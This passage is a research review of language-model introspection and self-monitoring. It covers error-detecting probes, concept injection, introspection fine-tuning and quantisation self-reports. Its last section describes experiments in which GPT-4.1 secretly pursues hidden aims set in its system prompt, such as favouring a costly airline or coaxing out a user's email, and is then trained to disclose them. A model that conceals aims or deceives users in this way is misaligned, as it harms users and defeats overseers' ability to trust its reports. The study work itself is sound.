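Gnosis may only be recognising hard questions, a possibility that Kadavath and colleagues had to check for in their own models. Its mathematics test combines problems from several contests, some much harder than others, so a module could raise its AUROC by giving low scores to answers from the hardest contest, without detecting any mistakes.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe to predict whether a 2.6-billion-parameter model would answer logic puzzles correctly. The model is "looped", meaning that it runs its layers several times for each token. Kirin applied the probe to the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's predictions had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for predictions based on the model's token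 probabilities.

Most of that advantage disappeared in a second experiment that added facts about the puzzle, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needed. Token probabilities combined with these facts gave 0.681, and the hidden states gave 0.683. Combining all three gave 0.734, but that improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, so difficulty was the same within each pair. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so its score reflected more than difficulty. But a simple classifier given only the words in those 48 tokens scored 75%. Over a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong response reached its answer first and 52% of the time otherwise. It seems to have detected responses that were rushing to a conclusion, which a reader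 could have largely noticed from the text. On school mathematics problems, the probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

These results come from one small model and don't show that Gnosis works the same way, but they do show that it needs to be tested by comparing pairs of answers to the same problem, using new problems. This would be easy, since Ghasemabadi and Niu already collected two answers to each mathematics problem for training.

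Another experiment also suggests that Gnosis detects general signs of error. A module trained on Qwen3-1.7B judged the math answers of the larger Qwen3-4B-Thinking with an AUROC of 0.93, close to the 0.96 of a module trained on the larger model itself. Transfer worked best between models with similar writing styles. The small model's module wouldn't fit the larger model's wider hidden states, so presumably the small model reads the larger one's answer and the module reads the small model's activations. If so, the module judges answers almost as well without any internal signals from the model that wrote them.

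### A signal about the model and a signal the model uses

Attaching Gnosis doesn't change how the language model behaves, because the network computes the same probability for every token with or without it. Suppose the model answers 404 to 17 × 24, and Gnosis gives that answer a 5% chance of being right. If a user then asks "are you sure?", the model will reply as it would have without Gnosis.

A separate program has to act on the module's score, for example by discarding the answer, sending the question to a stronger model, or writing the score into the prompt. Only the last option gives the score to the language model, which receives it as text from outside. Training a model to state its own confidence, or to describe its activations in words, is a different approach.

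Ghasemabadi and Niu call Gnosis a "self-awareness mechanism". In the functional sense of awareness, that description fits a system made up of the language model, Gnosis and a program that uses the score, but not the language model alone. The score also comes without an explanation, so it can't show which step to repair.

The easiest use for such a signal is deciding which answers to keep. When Kirin withheld the 30% of answers that a probe rated lowest, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 points. Kirin also tried to use the signal to improve the reasoning itself, by pushing activations in directions derived from probes, branching from altered states, giving extra loops to questions that the probe marked as hard, and training a small adapter to respond to the signal. None of these methods produced better answers.

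A direction in a model's activations may indicate an error without being useful for correcting it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) examines this by pushing models' activations towards declining to answer. The models switched to declining more readily when they had been uncertain about their wrong answers than when they had been confident. In one LLaMA model, a push strong enough to raise the rate of declining by 40 percentage points on confident errors also raised it by 33 points on questions the model had answered correctly. Confident errors, already the hardest to detect from a model's answer probabilities, are therefore also hard to correct this way.

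Editing a model's activations can make a monitor that reads them less accurate. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo (2026) scored hidden states to decide whether a supplied document contained the answer to a question, and the system declined to answer if the score was low. The score made the right decision 83% of the time, and this fell by less than 3 percentage points on average when it was used on a different dataset. Luo then tried to improve the model's answers in the same pass by editing its activations, but this changed the hidden state being scored and made the score less accurate. Training a small network to reconstruct the unedited state removed 63% of the interference in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A score that worked on an unedited model therefore needs to be tested again once the system starts editing activations.

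### Agents that ignored their own monitors

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) studied reinforcement-learning agents that could use information about themselves but didn't have to. The agents had about 37,000 parameters and were not language models. In most of the experiments, they moved through a simulated one-dimensional world, eating food and avoiding predators.

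Xie gave each agent three monitoring modules. One produced a confidence score and a measure of surprise, another predicted the agent's internal state five steps ahead, and the third estimated a "felt duration" that adjusted how much the agent valued future rewards. Xie used auxiliary losses to train the modules to predict the agent's internal states, and fed the modules' outputs back to the agent as extra inputs.

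The agents learned to ignore the modules. In one run, the confidence score stayed around 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.002, even when a predator caught the agent. Changing the score by 0.5 barely affected which action the agent chose. Xie thinks this happened because the modules only re-encoded, with a delay, information the agent already had from its observations.

Xie then put the monitors on the decision path. The confidence score *c* now scaled the agent's incentive to explore by 1.5 − *c*. Surprise triggered an exchange of information between parts of the network, and the predictions of future states went directly into the part that chose actions. Xie compared 20 runs of each design in a harder world, where predators alternated between active and passive phases and some food was poisonous:

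| Agent | Food eaten per death |
|---|---|
| Monitors added as extra inputs | 0.90 |
| Monitors on the decision path | 1.08 |
| No monitors | 1.03 |
| No monitors, larger network | 1.18 |

Moving the monitors onto the decision path improved on the add-on design by 0.62 standard deviations (*p* = 0.06). The advantage over having no monitors was only 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.67). A larger network without monitors did at least as well. The new design may therefore have helped by undoing harm from the add-ons or by giving the part that chose actions more inputs.

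Xie concludes that self-monitoring belongs on the decision pathway. This is sensible advice for making a monitor affect behaviour, but the monitor also needs a training target that makes its output informative, such as the labelled answers used for Gnosis. No auxiliary loss trained the confidence score to match how well the agent was doing, so its collapse is not very surprising. If the score stayed at 0.47 in the new design, it would multiply the incentive to explore by 1.03 at every step. The agent couldn't bypass the score, but would get no information about its performance from a constant value.

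The lesson may not apply to language models. In MAPR's ordinary training, the predictions were not passed to the solutions either, yet the model got better at mathematics, perhaps because the same weights produced both.

### The State Stream Transformer

A standard language model carries information forward through the tokens it has written and through stored results that its attention heads can consult. Aviss (2025), in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, added another route. At each layer, the modified network mixes a little of the previous token's output from that layer into the current computation:

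*h*(mixed) = (1 − *α*) *h* + *α* · norm(*C*)

Here *h* is the current hidden state, *C* is the saved output, and "norm" rescales it. Aviss usually set *α* to 2.7%. The network can also make several passes over a token before writing it, updating *C* each time. Aviss applied this to Llama 3.1 8B without further training.

The claim of metacognition rests mainly on the model's responses to one prompt, in which it was told that it was experimental and that its "training patterns tell lies", and was asked to work out how its mind feels to think. With a small *α* and no extra passes, the model stuttered, repeated words, and wrote that it was getting "a little bit" confused. Aviss interprets this as the model's awareness of its own state.

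Aviss ran a control to check whether any model that saw itself repeating words would comment on it. He forced similar repetitions on the unmodified Llama, which made no such comments, though Aviss acknowledges that other patterns of repetition might produce them. The control also doesn't test the most obvious alternative, that disturbing the hidden states makes the text stranger in general. Adding random noise of the same size, or a saved state from an unrelated conversation, would have tested that.

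The unmodified model also wrote about disorientation and uncertainty in response to this prompt, so the theme came largely from the request. When Aviss asked the modified model for a joke, it also repeated words ("did did") but didn't comment on the repetition. To show monitoring, an experimenter would need to vary the disturbance without mentioning it and check, across many ordinary prompts, whether the model's comments changed with the disturbance.

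The benchmark results don't support the claim either. Aviss reports 89.0% on GSM8K, compared with a published 84.5% for Llama, and 91.0% on ARC Challenge, a science test, compared with 86.9%. To get these scores, Aviss ran every question with two extra passes per token and then retried only the wrong answers with four. The retry could rescue wrong answers but never spoil right ones, the same flaw that Huang and colleagues found in Reflexion. Before the retry, the model had 224 of 1,319 answers wrong on GSM8K and 160 of 1,172 on ARC. That is 83.0% and 86.3% right, slightly below the unmodified model on both. (The GSM8K comparison is also uneven, because Llama's published score used eight worked examples in the prompt.)

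In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), Aviss trained the design into a 27-billion-parameter model and compared it with a much better control, a model that had the same fine-tuning without the state stream. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the control scored 46.0%. With one pass per token, the state-stream model scored 51.0% or 55.1%, depending on how the hardware batched the questions. The gain may be a real benefit of the architecture.

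The headline score of 61.1% again depends on knowing the right answers, because the evaluation starts with one pass per token and tries up to four, stopping as soon as the answer is correct. With the extra attempts, the model correctly answered 20 of the 97 questions it first got wrong. Three random guesses at each of these four-option questions would have gotten about 56 right.

When every question got the same number of passes, accuracy fell from 55.1% with one pass to 42.9% with four. The extra passes turned 36 right answers wrong and corrected only 12 wrong ones. A model that monitored its own reasoning should be able to stop before that happens, but Aviss notes that this one has no mechanism of its own for deciding when to stop. Aviss proposes a separately trained probe that reads the model's state at the first generated token and chooses the number of passes. The state stream gives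 the model more computation, but the monitoring would again come from outside the model.

### SAGE-nano's explanations of its own choices

*Thinking About Thinking* (Jha, Paudel and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE-nano, a 4-billion-parameter model designed to explain the reasons behind its answers, which a single score can't do. The model first solves a problem, then performs "inverse reasoning", in which a module examines the attention weights and hidden states from the solution to find points where the model made an important choice. The module generates five alternatives for each choice, assigns a confidence score and writes an explanation. If the explanation isn't consistent enough with the original reasoning, the module revises it.

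For the equation 3*x* + 2 = 14, SAGE-nano generated an explanation that it had considered substitution, algebra and a graph, and had chosen algebra because it generalises best. The paper gives no evidence that the model considered a graph. The procedure generates the alternatives after the solution is complete, so the explanation may describe options that played no part in the choice. A first check would be to run the model on the equation many times and see whether it ever tries a graph. If it never does, the claim that it rejected one would be hard to believe.

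Fifteen researchers rated the explanations 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, defined as correctness "relative to actual model behavior". Like the ratings from readers of Think²'s answers, theirs can't establish that kind of correctness. The comparison methods included LIME and SHAP, which score how much each part of the input mattered but don't describe the reasoning in words, so fluent prose probably had an advantage. The paper also reports 89.3% accuracy at identifying decision points but doesn't explain how the correct ones were determined. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations have no objective ground truth and could create a false sense of understanding.

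They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the inverse-analysis layer, accuracy on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, fell from 87.3% to 82.1%. But the main results table lists the complete model at 74.6% on the same test. The text reports a lead of 5.2 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matches the 87.3% figure, while the main table shows Claude 7.5 points ahead. The paper lists the extra computing time as 14% in one place and 40% in another.

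The paper's analysis of one of SAGE-nano's errors is inconsistent. The model calculated how many teams had played in a tournament of 156 games, where each pair of teams met once, and answered 18. The paper attributes the answer to an arithmetic error but also lists 18 as the correct answer. Eighteen teams would play 153 games, and no whole number of teams would play 156.

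## Training a model to report its internal states

SAGE-nano's explanations are hard to check because nobody knows which options the network considered. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering a network's activations themselves, because they then know what an accurate report would be and can check whether the model gives it. Unlike Gnosis, which outputs a score about the model, the models in these experiments describe their own states in words.

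### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this approach on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the answer, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a direction that stands for the concept. While the model worked on a different prompt, Lindsey added this vector, *v*, to the hidden states *h* at one layer:

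*h* → *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the injection. In the new prompt, the model was told that researchers could inject "thoughts", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model said it detected a thought before correctly naming the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and injection strength, tested over 50 concepts. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

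A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could still raise no false alarms in 100 trials. If someone had tampered with one of 1,000 conversations, such a model would have a 20% chance of detecting the tampering and would raise about 30 false alarms in the other conversations.

The results also depend heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested any awareness of the concept. The model also sometimes mentioned the injected concept while denying that it had detected a thought. After an injection of "ocean", for example, its denial included the sentence "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

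### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey treats a self-report as introspective if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that says it is a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training data. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that infers from its own odd sentences that something is wrong does not qualify. Finally, the report must come from a "metacognitive representation", an internal record of being in that state, and not just from a tendency to say a word.

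The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model may complete "I am thinking about" with "bread" without having detected the vector beforehand. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether there was an injected thought at all, because the vector has no obvious connection to the answer "yes". Lindsey regards the results as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion and does not claim to have demonstrated it.

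An injection could still produce a "yes" by a shortcut, for example by making the model less sure of any "no". Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, warn about such shortcuts, in which an intervention causes an accurate report without passing through the reported state. Lindsey checked for one by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

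Smaller models can fail this check completely. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They measured how far each injection favoured "yes" over "no", both on the question about injected thoughts and on questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so a "yes" from this model carried no information about the injection. (An appendix to the paper interprets the same correlation as a sign of genuine sensitivity, but equal shifts on both kinds of question support the main text's conclusion.)

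### Training a model to name the injected concept

Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, tried to teach the skill directly by using LoRA to fine-tune DeepSeek-7B on 40 concepts. The study added each concept's vector only at the last token of the prompt and trained the model to name the injected concept or, in half the examples, to say that there was no injected thought.

Before training, the model detected and named the concept in 1 of 240 trials. On 20 new concepts, the trained model did so 85% of the time at the lowest injection strength and 55% at the highest, averaging 70%. It raised no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection. But those trials differed only in the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence about false alarms in other conversations.

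The success with new concepts is less surprising given that a vector for "volcano", for example, already pushes the network towards the word "volcano". Training may only have to teach the model when to say "I detect" and to let that word follow. Fonseca Rivera similarly describes the result as a decoding skill that need not involve any internal record of being in an unusual state.

The model detected 95% of injections at every strength, even as it got worse at naming them. Detecting an injection and identifying it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

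### Introspection Fine-Tuning

Because of the bias towards "yes", Hahami and colleagues chose a task in which saying yes doesn't help. The model reads ten numbered sentences, drawn from a pool of 100 neutral ones. While it processes one sentence, the researchers add a vector to the activations for that sentence's words, without changing the text. The prompt ends just before a sentence number, which the model has to supply.

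Training uses cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as pretraining, on that one prediction:

*L* = −log *p*(*i* | prompt)

Since the injected sentence is chosen at random, guessing gives 10% accuracy.

The six training conditions combine two choices about the layer with three about the vector. The researchers injected either always at layer 3 or at a random layer. The vector was random noise, a concept, or a concept that the model also had to name after giving the sentence number. They then tested the models on new concepts and on an untrained task, in which two sentences receive injections of different strengths and the model has to pick the stronger. These are the results for Llama 1B, averaged over layers and strengths:

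| Training | Finding the sentence | Picking the stronger injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 30.2% |
| Layer 3, noise | 19.2% | 41.7% |
| Layer 3, concept | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| Layer 3, concept and name | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Random layer, noise | 14.9% | 37.6% |
| Random layer, concept | 60.6% | 47.8% |
| Random layer, concept and name | 55.5% | 52.2% |
| *Guessing* | *10%* | *50%* |

The rise from 9.6% to 60.6% is substantial, but larger models gained less. With concept vectors at random layers, the 3B model went from 14.4% to 34.7% and the 8B model from 16.8% to 28.3%. This may be because activations tend to be larger in bigger models and later layers, so a vector of fixed size disturbs them less.

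The untrained task gives weaker support. Hahami and colleagues present the rise from 30.2% to 52.2% as generalisation, but 52.2% is about what guessing would achieve. The starting score is also odd, because the test swaps the two strengths within each pair. A model that always chose the same sentence would score exactly 50%, so to score 30% it would have to favour the weaker injection. At the trained model's best combination of layer and strengths, accuracy was 100%, up from 49.9% before training, so the skill transfers in some settings. In the rest, the trained model must have averaged no better than chance.

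Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general way to read disturbances in its activations. If so, training on noise should have helped more than it did, since noise is a disturbance too. But noise may be a poor training signal. Lindsey needed much stronger random vectors to get any reports from Opus 4.1, and even then only 9 trials in 100 succeeded.

Every list in the training examples contains an injection, and the prompt supplies the beginning of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought". The model therefore learns to locate an injection but not to tell whether one is present, and a monitor would need to do both.

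### Information that a model has but does not report

The location of an injection may also be very easy to read from the model's activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a nine-sentence version of the task to OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation. On the same trials, the researchers trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

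| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in pretraining, the model's activations contained nearly all the information about the injection's location, but the model didn't report it. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a model can report the same information itself. The finished base model reported the location well without special training, but only in some settings. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from the first layer to layer 6, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%, while the probe still reached 83.1%.

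Even in a network with random weights, before any pretraining, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. This is possible because attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a large disturbance leaves traces in later tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from the injected sentence, the traces disappeared.

So Introspection Fine-Tuning may teach a model to attach sentence numbers to a signal that the architecture passes along even without this training. The model's report would still depend on an internal state, but this would give little reason to expect the model to report how it solved an equation, where the relevant information may be much harder to extract.

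In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) found the same gap with quantisation, a change that users make to models in practice. Quantisation saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. The four models in the study could not reliably say whether they were quantised, much as patients with the neurological condition anosognosia are unaware of their own impairment. Showing the models their own writing didn't help. A probe could barely distinguish the three precisions from the text, with just under 40% accuracy where guessing gives 33%. It could distinguish them almost perfectly from the activations after the first quantised layer.

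Izawa and colleagues then trained a single LoRA adapter on the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of a model so that each version would report its own precision. All three received identical prompts, so the right answer could only come from their internal states. After training, all three answered correctly 100% of the time, even on new wordings of the question.

The skill failed when the quantisation method changed. The researchers had trained the adapter on GPTQ, a common method, with weights in groups of 128. With two other methods, AWQ and simple rounding, the 8-bit models all reported 16 bits. Accuracy also dropped sharply when GPTQ used groups of 64 or 256, and training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. Each method apparently leaves its own pattern in the activations, and the adapter had learned to match labels to those patterns.

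When the researchers asked the trained models whether they were abnormal or quantised, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions answered yes more often, but so did the unquantised ones. The models had learned to answer "4-bit" without connecting that answer to being quantised.

This makes the success with new concepts in the injection experiments less reassuring. Researchers extract and add the vectors for "castle" and "volcano" in the same way, so a new concept may be a much smaller change than a new quantisation method.

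### The dispute over privileged access

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must draw on internal information that an observer couldn't get from the input (privileged access). The model must also have a representation about one of its other representations, for instance that its normal state has been disturbed (second-order computation).

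Access to internal states does not by itself amount to introspection, because a language model computes everything from its hidden states. It uses them even to judge whether a film review is positive, which no one considers introspection. Singh and colleagues also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a threshold could be highly accurate without being introspection.

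Some published tests don't require privileged access to a model's internal states. In one, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's activations, put some labelled examples in the prompt and asked the model to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues matched the model's accuracy with a probe given only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. In another test, models had to predict how strongly their activations favoured a remembered fact over a false one in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, compared with 55% for a probe given only the two competing names, such as "Paris" and "Rome".

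These results mean that success on the tests is no evidence that the models examined their internal states, though the results don't prove that the models relied on the text.

Comparing how well models predict themselves and each other gives better evidence. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour without reasoning first, such as the fifth word of a response they hadn't written yet. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). One of the four tasks, in which a model writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess, is a weak test because the copy could guess correctly simply by having the same word associations. A model may also predict its own next words by starting to compute them. Singh and colleagues accept that such simulation gives privileged access, but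 not that it shows second-order computation.

Detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, because the text contains no trace of the vector. Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model could succeed by reporting anything unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, often classified these trials as injections. Even when the models could also answer "manipulated text", they failed to distinguish these trials from injections.

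A prompt like that presumably makes the concept unusually active inside the network, so a model that reports an injected thought may be right about its state and wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does monitor its states could make this mistake. Their result is a good reason not to use such reports to detect tampering, but the models may still monitor their states in some less specific way.

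### Replies from inside the network

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models detect injected concept vectors, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They tested whether injections work by pushing the network along a single "yes" direction, in which case reversing a vector should turn a yes into a no. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions.

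The researchers traced detection to two groups of internal features. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. In earlier layers, a very large number of "evidence carriers" respond to disturbances, each most strongly in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers reset 200 gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

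This largely answers the concern that that model has a general bias towards "yes". It does not answer Singh and colleagues, because we would expect a general anomaly detector to have many weak sensors that together switch off a default "no".

The study also suggests that models can report more than they normally do. Removing the direction that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but the model also gave false alarms in 7.3% of trials without an injection. Training a single vector that stays switched on raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without adding false alarms. Macar and colleagues think this vector mostly makes the model more likely to report what its existing mechanism detects. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied injections in its answers,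 although its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting them. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible made its reports much more sensitive to injections.

Untrained models can look less capable than they are. But training could raise the detection rate either by making a model more likely to report what it could already detect or by giving it something new to report.

The most direct way to address shortcuts is to change how the training data are made. Suppose an internal signal is usually high when a text is about medicine. A model trained to report the signal could learn to report the topic instead. If researchers set the signal themselves, independently of the topic, this shortcut stops working and the model has to learn a better strategy. Rubin and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tang and colleagues in which training on such interventions made models rely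 less on correlated signals.

Introspection Fine-Tuning already follows this principle in part, because the injected sentence is chosen at random and the text can't reveal the choice. The quantisation experiment also used identical prompts for all three precisions, yet the adapter still learned patterns specific to one method. Making the text uninformative doesn't stop a model from using other internal consequences of the change, so researchers would have to vary those as well.

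There is also some evidence that training on explanations can lead to more than imitation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than that of the model it was learning to explain, but only while the training explanations stayed close enough to what the trained model itself did.

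### What a convincing test would need to rule out

Each of these shortcuts calls for a different control:

| Shortcut | Control |
|---|---|
| The injection makes "yes" more likely | Inject during unrelated questions whose answer is no, and include trials without an injection |
| The text gives away the answer | Check whether a classifier that sees only the text can do as well |
| The model infers its state from its own words | Score the report before the injection has affected the visible text |
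| Anything unusual triggers a report | Add trials that manipulate only the prompt, with a separate answer for them |
| The report follows a correlated signal | Change the signal and the reported state independently |
| Training taught a few specific patterns | Test kinds of change that were absent from training |

Experiments need a separate control for the wording of the prompt. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) kept the intervention the same on three open models and changed only the examples in the prompt, and the models' reports changed with the examples. One suggestion in the discussion of Morris and Plunkett's post is to mention one concept in the prompt and inject another, which should lead a model that is making up its answer to say no.

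A model that passed all of these tests would be giving grounded reports. To show that it also represents its own state, researchers would need to find a part of the network that, when disabled, makes the reports fail but leaves the state's other effects intact. Macar and colleagues' experiment with the gates comes closest. Resetting the gates removed about three-quarters of detections, but the model still named the concept 46.2% of the time when the researchers started its answer with "yes", compared with 57.7% before the reset.

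The test should also include states that arise during ordinary work. Morris and Plunkett value grounded reports because stored self-knowledge, such as "I am risk-seeking", may fail in unfamiliar situations, and training can't provide an answer for every situation in advance. Neither Fonseca Rivera nor Hahami and colleagues tested whether their trained models could report anything other than an injection. A conflict between a remembered fact and a false statement in the prompt would be a good state to test. Researchers could use pairs of names that don't reveal which side the network favours, change the strength of each side internally, and check whether the report changes to match.

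## Training a model to disclose learned behaviour and hidden aims

An injected vector is an artificial state that lasts for one response. Developers have more use for reports about behaviour a model learned in training, such as flattering users, or about an aim it is hiding. A model may fail to report these because it has no usable information about them, or because it has the information and withholds it.

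Suppose a model that screens loan applications has learned to give lower scores to applicants from certain countries. If the model can't access that pattern when reporting on itself, it will deny any bias, even if it is honest. If its instructions instead describe the bias and tell it not to disclose it, the model could report the bias but will probably deny it. The two denials look alike, but training the model to be candid can help only with the second, because it can't supply information the model lacks.

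### Preferences that a model could not guess

To measure what a model knows about itself, researchers need a disposition whose details they know and the model can't guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom always chose between things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, and each character had a secret, random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute.

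A program scored each option by putting its attributes on a common scale, multiplying each by its weight and adding up the results. For example, if Macbeth's weights are +80 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height, and we ignore the other three attributes, a condo that scores 0.7 for area and 0.9 for height gets 80 × 0.7 − 60 × 0.9 = 2 points. One that scores 0.5 and 0.3 gets 22, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo with the lower ceiling. The training data contained 50 such choices for each character but never the weights.

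The models then made new choices, from which Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights they were really using. In separate conversations, the models stated their weights. A second round of training showed them the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. These are the correlations between the weights the models stated and the weights they used:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
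|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| *Untrained preferences, before training on reports* | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| *Untrained preferences, after training on reports* | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were close to useless, so general knowledge of what people like in a condo can't explain the trained models' success. At a correlation of 0.54, the reports accounted for only 29% of the variation in the weights, and at 0.74 they accounted for 55%. For comparison, the highest correlation for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

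The last two rows matter most in practice, because they concern 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. They are also harder to interpret, because these preferences aren't random and a model could describe many of them by reporting what most people want. Some of the gain may also come from learning to use the scale. A model that avoids noisy condos might at first report +80 for noise, to mean that noise matters a lot, and then learn to report −80.

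Plunkett and colleagues are agnostic about whether the models introspected. Training on the choices may, as a side effect, have made the models tend to state matching weights without introspecting.

A model can also learn a preference well before it can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to make the right choices, but only the largest showed signs of reporting its new preferences. In one run with that model, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, while its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, though the training never included a report.

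Over the same period, the preferences moved to earlier layers of the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the part of the model that puts information into words can use only what reaches it early enough. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained later ones as well. The early drop in accuracy also disappeared when they let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before it reported, perhaps because it could first make a few trial choices and use them to work out its preferences.

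### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make GPT-4.1 more willing to disclose hidden aims. They put the aims in the model's own instructions, so it always had the information.

The training uses 385 school-level questions and includes nothing about aims. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, which makes 770 short conversations. In each conversation, the assistant gives one of the answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The model is trained on both of the assistant's turns, so it learns to make mistakes as well as to admit them. On new questions, it gave a false answer 39% of the time and correctly judged whether an answer was true 96% of the time.

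Li and colleagues then ran the model on four tasks, some of them more than 100 turns long. As a travel planner, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly favouring American Airlines, which was far more expensive. As a tutor, it had to get the user's email address without asking for it directly. The researchers put the hidden aim in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation, along with an instruction to keep it confidential. In control runs, the model had no hidden aim.

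After each run, they asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it was pursuing a secret objective. They scored the answers with F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's admissions that were true and *R* is the share of runs with a hidden aim in which it admitted one. A model that always denies having an aim scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Each topic had two questions:

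| Topic of the questions | GPT-4.1 | Trained model | Trained model, asked about GPT-4.1's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.93 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03, 0.13 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.86, 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.13, 0.02 | 0.89, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.70 |
| Harm | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.55 | 0.22, 0.51 |

False admissions were rare, at no more than 1% on the direct question about hidden aims. When Li and colleagues asked what the aim was, the trained model gave between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original GPT-4.1 gave none. In a harder version, the prompt supplied an innocent decoy aim for the model to mention if questioned, and disclosure stayed the same on three of the four tasks. The trained model pursued its hidden aims as often as before.

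The results for harm are weak partly because of the wording. Booking an expensive airline is undesirable but not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training also makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful.

In the last column of the table, the trained model answered questions about runs that the original GPT-4.1 had produced, and it did almost as well. It didn't need access to the states that had produced the behaviour, because the aim was in the text it was given. The experiment therefore tests only whether the model will disclose an aim.

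Even as a test of willingness, the experiment is hard to interpret, because the order to keep quiet came from the system prompt and a model that had simply become worse at following system prompts would also disclose more. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt on an unrelated matter, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but doubt that it was the main cause. That seems plausible, since obedience fell only modestly while the model went from admitting almost nothing to admitting almost everything. To settle the matter, they suggest a test in which a model can be honest without disobeying anyone.

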